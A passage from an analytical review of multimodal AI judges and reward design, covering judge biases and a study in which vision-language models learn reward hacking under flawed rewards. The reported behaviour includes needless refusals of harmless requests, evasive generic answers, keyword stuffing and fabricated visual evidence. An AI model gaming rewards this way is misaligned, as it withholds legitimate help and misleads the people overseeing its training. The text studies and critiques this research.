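A sensitivity of 0.19 means that a response's score falls from 9 to about 7.5 when the picture is black. Several of these judges would therefore give a plausible description a high reward almost regardless of the image. GPT-5.1 was less sensitive than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-30B, so general ability does not guarantee a good judge. Because the formula ignores increases, random variation in the scores adds a little to the sensitivity, and even the lowest values may be too high.

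Gemini 3 Pro did best when given a black image and nearly tied for first when given an unrelated one. This is somewhat reassuring for ClaimDiff-RL, which used the model's preview version as its judge. But detecting that the whole picture is wrong is much easier than detecting one wrong object in a correct picture.

### Agreement on narrower tasks

Judges agree with people more often when the task is narrow and the judge has good references. In *Devils in Question Relay* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored captions that were supposed to describe only the sound or only the pictures of a video, using a reference description of each. Its preferences matched people's on 89% of pairs for sound and 87% for video, close to the 93% and 90% agreement between people. The annotators used the same references and criteria as GPT-4.1, which probably raised the agreement. FENSE matched people's preferences on 72.8% of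 pairs of model-written Clotho captions, but this figure is not directly comparable because the metric is older, the captions are different and the test had no ties.

Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the judges could all make the same mistake. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) tests three judges on whether descriptions of satellite and aerial images contain a hallucination. When the other two judges agreed, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max each matched them more than 90% of the time. This leaves out cases where the other two disagreed, which are probably the hardest. The paper does report that the judges' relative order stayed the same in a comparison with human labels.

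### Length, style and a judge's own family

In CapArena, people chose the longer caption more often than chance despite their instructions. This is not necessarily a bias, because longer captions often contain more correct detail. A better test would vary length and correctness separately.

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 1,610 pairs of solutions to test judges for length bias. Some pair a short correct solution with a long wrong one, and in others the lengths are reversed. The hardest pairs contrast a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: 12", with a detailed but wrong chain of reasoning. They report length bias in small general models and in specialised judges, and say that such weaknesses persist in larger commercial models, including the GPT series. Their questions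 come from maths and reasoning tests, so the size of the bias may differ for captions.

Ye and colleagues, who developed BalCapRL, warn that arena comparisons can also favour fluent but generic captions. Their experiment without the precision score supports this.

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Lee and colleagues cite several studies that found this bias in text models, as well as biases towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position. They also cite earlier work that examined all three biases in multimodal judges. For captions, Cheng and colleagues compared the models' win rates under each automatic method with their win rates under human judgement. The average difference was 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR. GPT-4o's own captions were among those it judged, but an average over all models does not show whether it favoured them.

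A bias of this kind would be hard to notice if the same model writes the reference captions, gives the rewards and scores the test, as Gemini did in ClaimDiff-RL. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. A reward turns many properties of an output into one number, so a faithful answer and an invented one can get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier for the model to produce.

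### An experiment on reward hacking

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what models learn from deliberately imperfect rewards. In the main task, the model receives an image and a request, and has to answer harmless requests but refuse risky ones. Some requests are ambiguous. Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters had supervised training, then GRPO on either 649 clear cases or 906 cases that included ambiguous ones.

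Yao and colleagues call their first reward "outcome-only". It depends only on the type of request and whether the response contains a refusal phrase, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, so it does not check whether the answer is correct.

| Request | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Suppose a model assigns probability $q$ to a request being risky and otherwise harmless. Refusing gets an average reward of $3q - 1.5(1 - q)$ and any other response gets the negative of that, so refusing gets the higher average reward whenever $q$ is above one third. In the training set of clear cases, 234 of the 649 requests (36%) were risky. A model that could not tell the two kinds apart would therefore get a higher average reward by refusing everything than by answering everything. The reward for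 answering a harmless question is +1.5 whether the answer is right or wrong.

The second reward, "answer-aware", is closer to the usual outcome reward. It gives less weight to whether the model answers or refuses, and adds as many as three points for words that also appear in a reference response. If the response contains a share $s$ of the reference's words, the reward adds $3\sqrt{s}$ points, so a quarter of the words adds 1.5. This part still measures word overlap, so "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" get the same score.

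The third reward adds a keyword check for visual evidence. Another model had listed about 19 visible things for each image. The response earns points for naming them and loses points for words that are in neither the list nor the reference response. A model can earn the extra points by mentioning a tree and a bench, even if they are irrelevant to the question.

### What the models learned

The evaluation uses Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, as its judge. The judge receives the image, the type of request and the reference response, and labels each output as reward hacking or not. Under its instructions, needless refusals, generic or irrelevant answers, and answers too cautious to be useful count as hacking. The instructions don't mention false statements about the image. The hacking rate therefore mostly measures evasive answers, and a lower rate does not mean less hallucination.

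The table shows the hacking rates on 320 clear test cases.

| Model size | First reward (%) | Second reward (%) | With keyword evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Comparing responses with a reference reduced hacking at every model size, and larger models hacked less. Adding the keyword evidence slightly increased hacking in all four models. Each increase was only 7 to 11 of the 320 responses, so any one could be due to chance, and the four results are not independent because the models answered the same questions. Still, there is no sign that the extra visual information helped.

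Ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate, for example from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model under the first reward and from 11.9% to 15.8% for the 32B model under the second. The increase is expected under the first reward, which gives a higher score for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it.

In a separate comparison, the arbiter scored each model's responses from 0 to 10 before and after reinforcement learning. Under the first reward, the average fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and by 0.64 for the 32B model, and 54.9% of the 32B model's responses got worse. Under the second reward, the average rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the 32B model's responses and 35% to 42% of the smaller models' responses still got worse.

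Yao and colleagues also examined whether training had created the hacking. They measured the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among only those test cases where the reward is higher after reinforcement learning than before. For example, if 40 of 100 responses are hacked, and the reward rose for 50 responses of which 25 are hacked, the overall hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. For the 2B and 32B models, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall rate under both main rewards, so the reward gains went disproportionately to hacked responses.

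This does not quite prove, as they claim, that training created new failures, because the measure does not check whether the earlier response to the same request was already evasive. A long refusal that becomes a short one can gain reward and count as a new failure. The fall in the arbiter's average scores is better evidence that training with the first reward did harm.

### Charts and semantic checking

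Yao and colleagues also trained the 2B model to answer questions about charts, with a reward that depended only on the format of the response. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. In one example, a trained model gave the correct answer but invented the visual evidence for it, so even a reward that checked the answer would have missed the fabrication.

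Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword check with a judge model that decides whether the response's main claims are grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in the image. On charts, adding this check to the second reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The keyword check had raised the rate on the safety task from 25.5% to 27.7%, so they conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable.

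The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. They say they varied only the method of checking, but the task also changed, from safety questions to charts. Qwen3-VL-235B both gave the grounding reward and measured the hacking, so some of the 1.5-point drop may come from the trained model learning what this particular judge accepts. Separating these explanations would require using both checks on the same task and having people or an unrelated model evaluate the results.

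### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues ran a stress test with a reward that no developer would choose. One exact refusal sentence scored 5, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" scored 1, and everything else scored −1. They compared GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline, as Luo's method does. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes how far one update can move the probabilities.

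The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO for the 2B, 4B and 8B models, and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 48.5% for the 4B and 45.5% for the 8B. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when developers are unsure of a reward.

They attribute GRPO's better performance to its division by the standard deviation, which shrinks extreme rewards. If one of eight samples contains the exact sentence and the others earn −1, that sample's advantage is 6 when the baseline is the average of the others, but about 2.6 after GRPO's normalisation. At the same learning rate, GRPO's update is less than half as large.

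In the 2B runs, reward rose more slowly with GRPO than with the other two algorithms, so longer training might have led to the same exploit. GRPO's normalisation also enlarges tiny differences between rewards, so it doesn't protect against a judge with a small but consistent bias, which is the more common problem in captioning.

All these results come from one family of models, which also includes the arbiter. A related model wrote the arbiter's reference responses. Yao and colleagues relied on the arbiter instead of large-scale human annotation, and they acknowledge that the hacking rates may reflect its biases. In Lee and colleagues' test, the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B often still gave high scores when the image was missing or wrong. If the 235B arbiter has the same weakness, it could detect a needless refusal from the text alone but miss many false statements about the picture.
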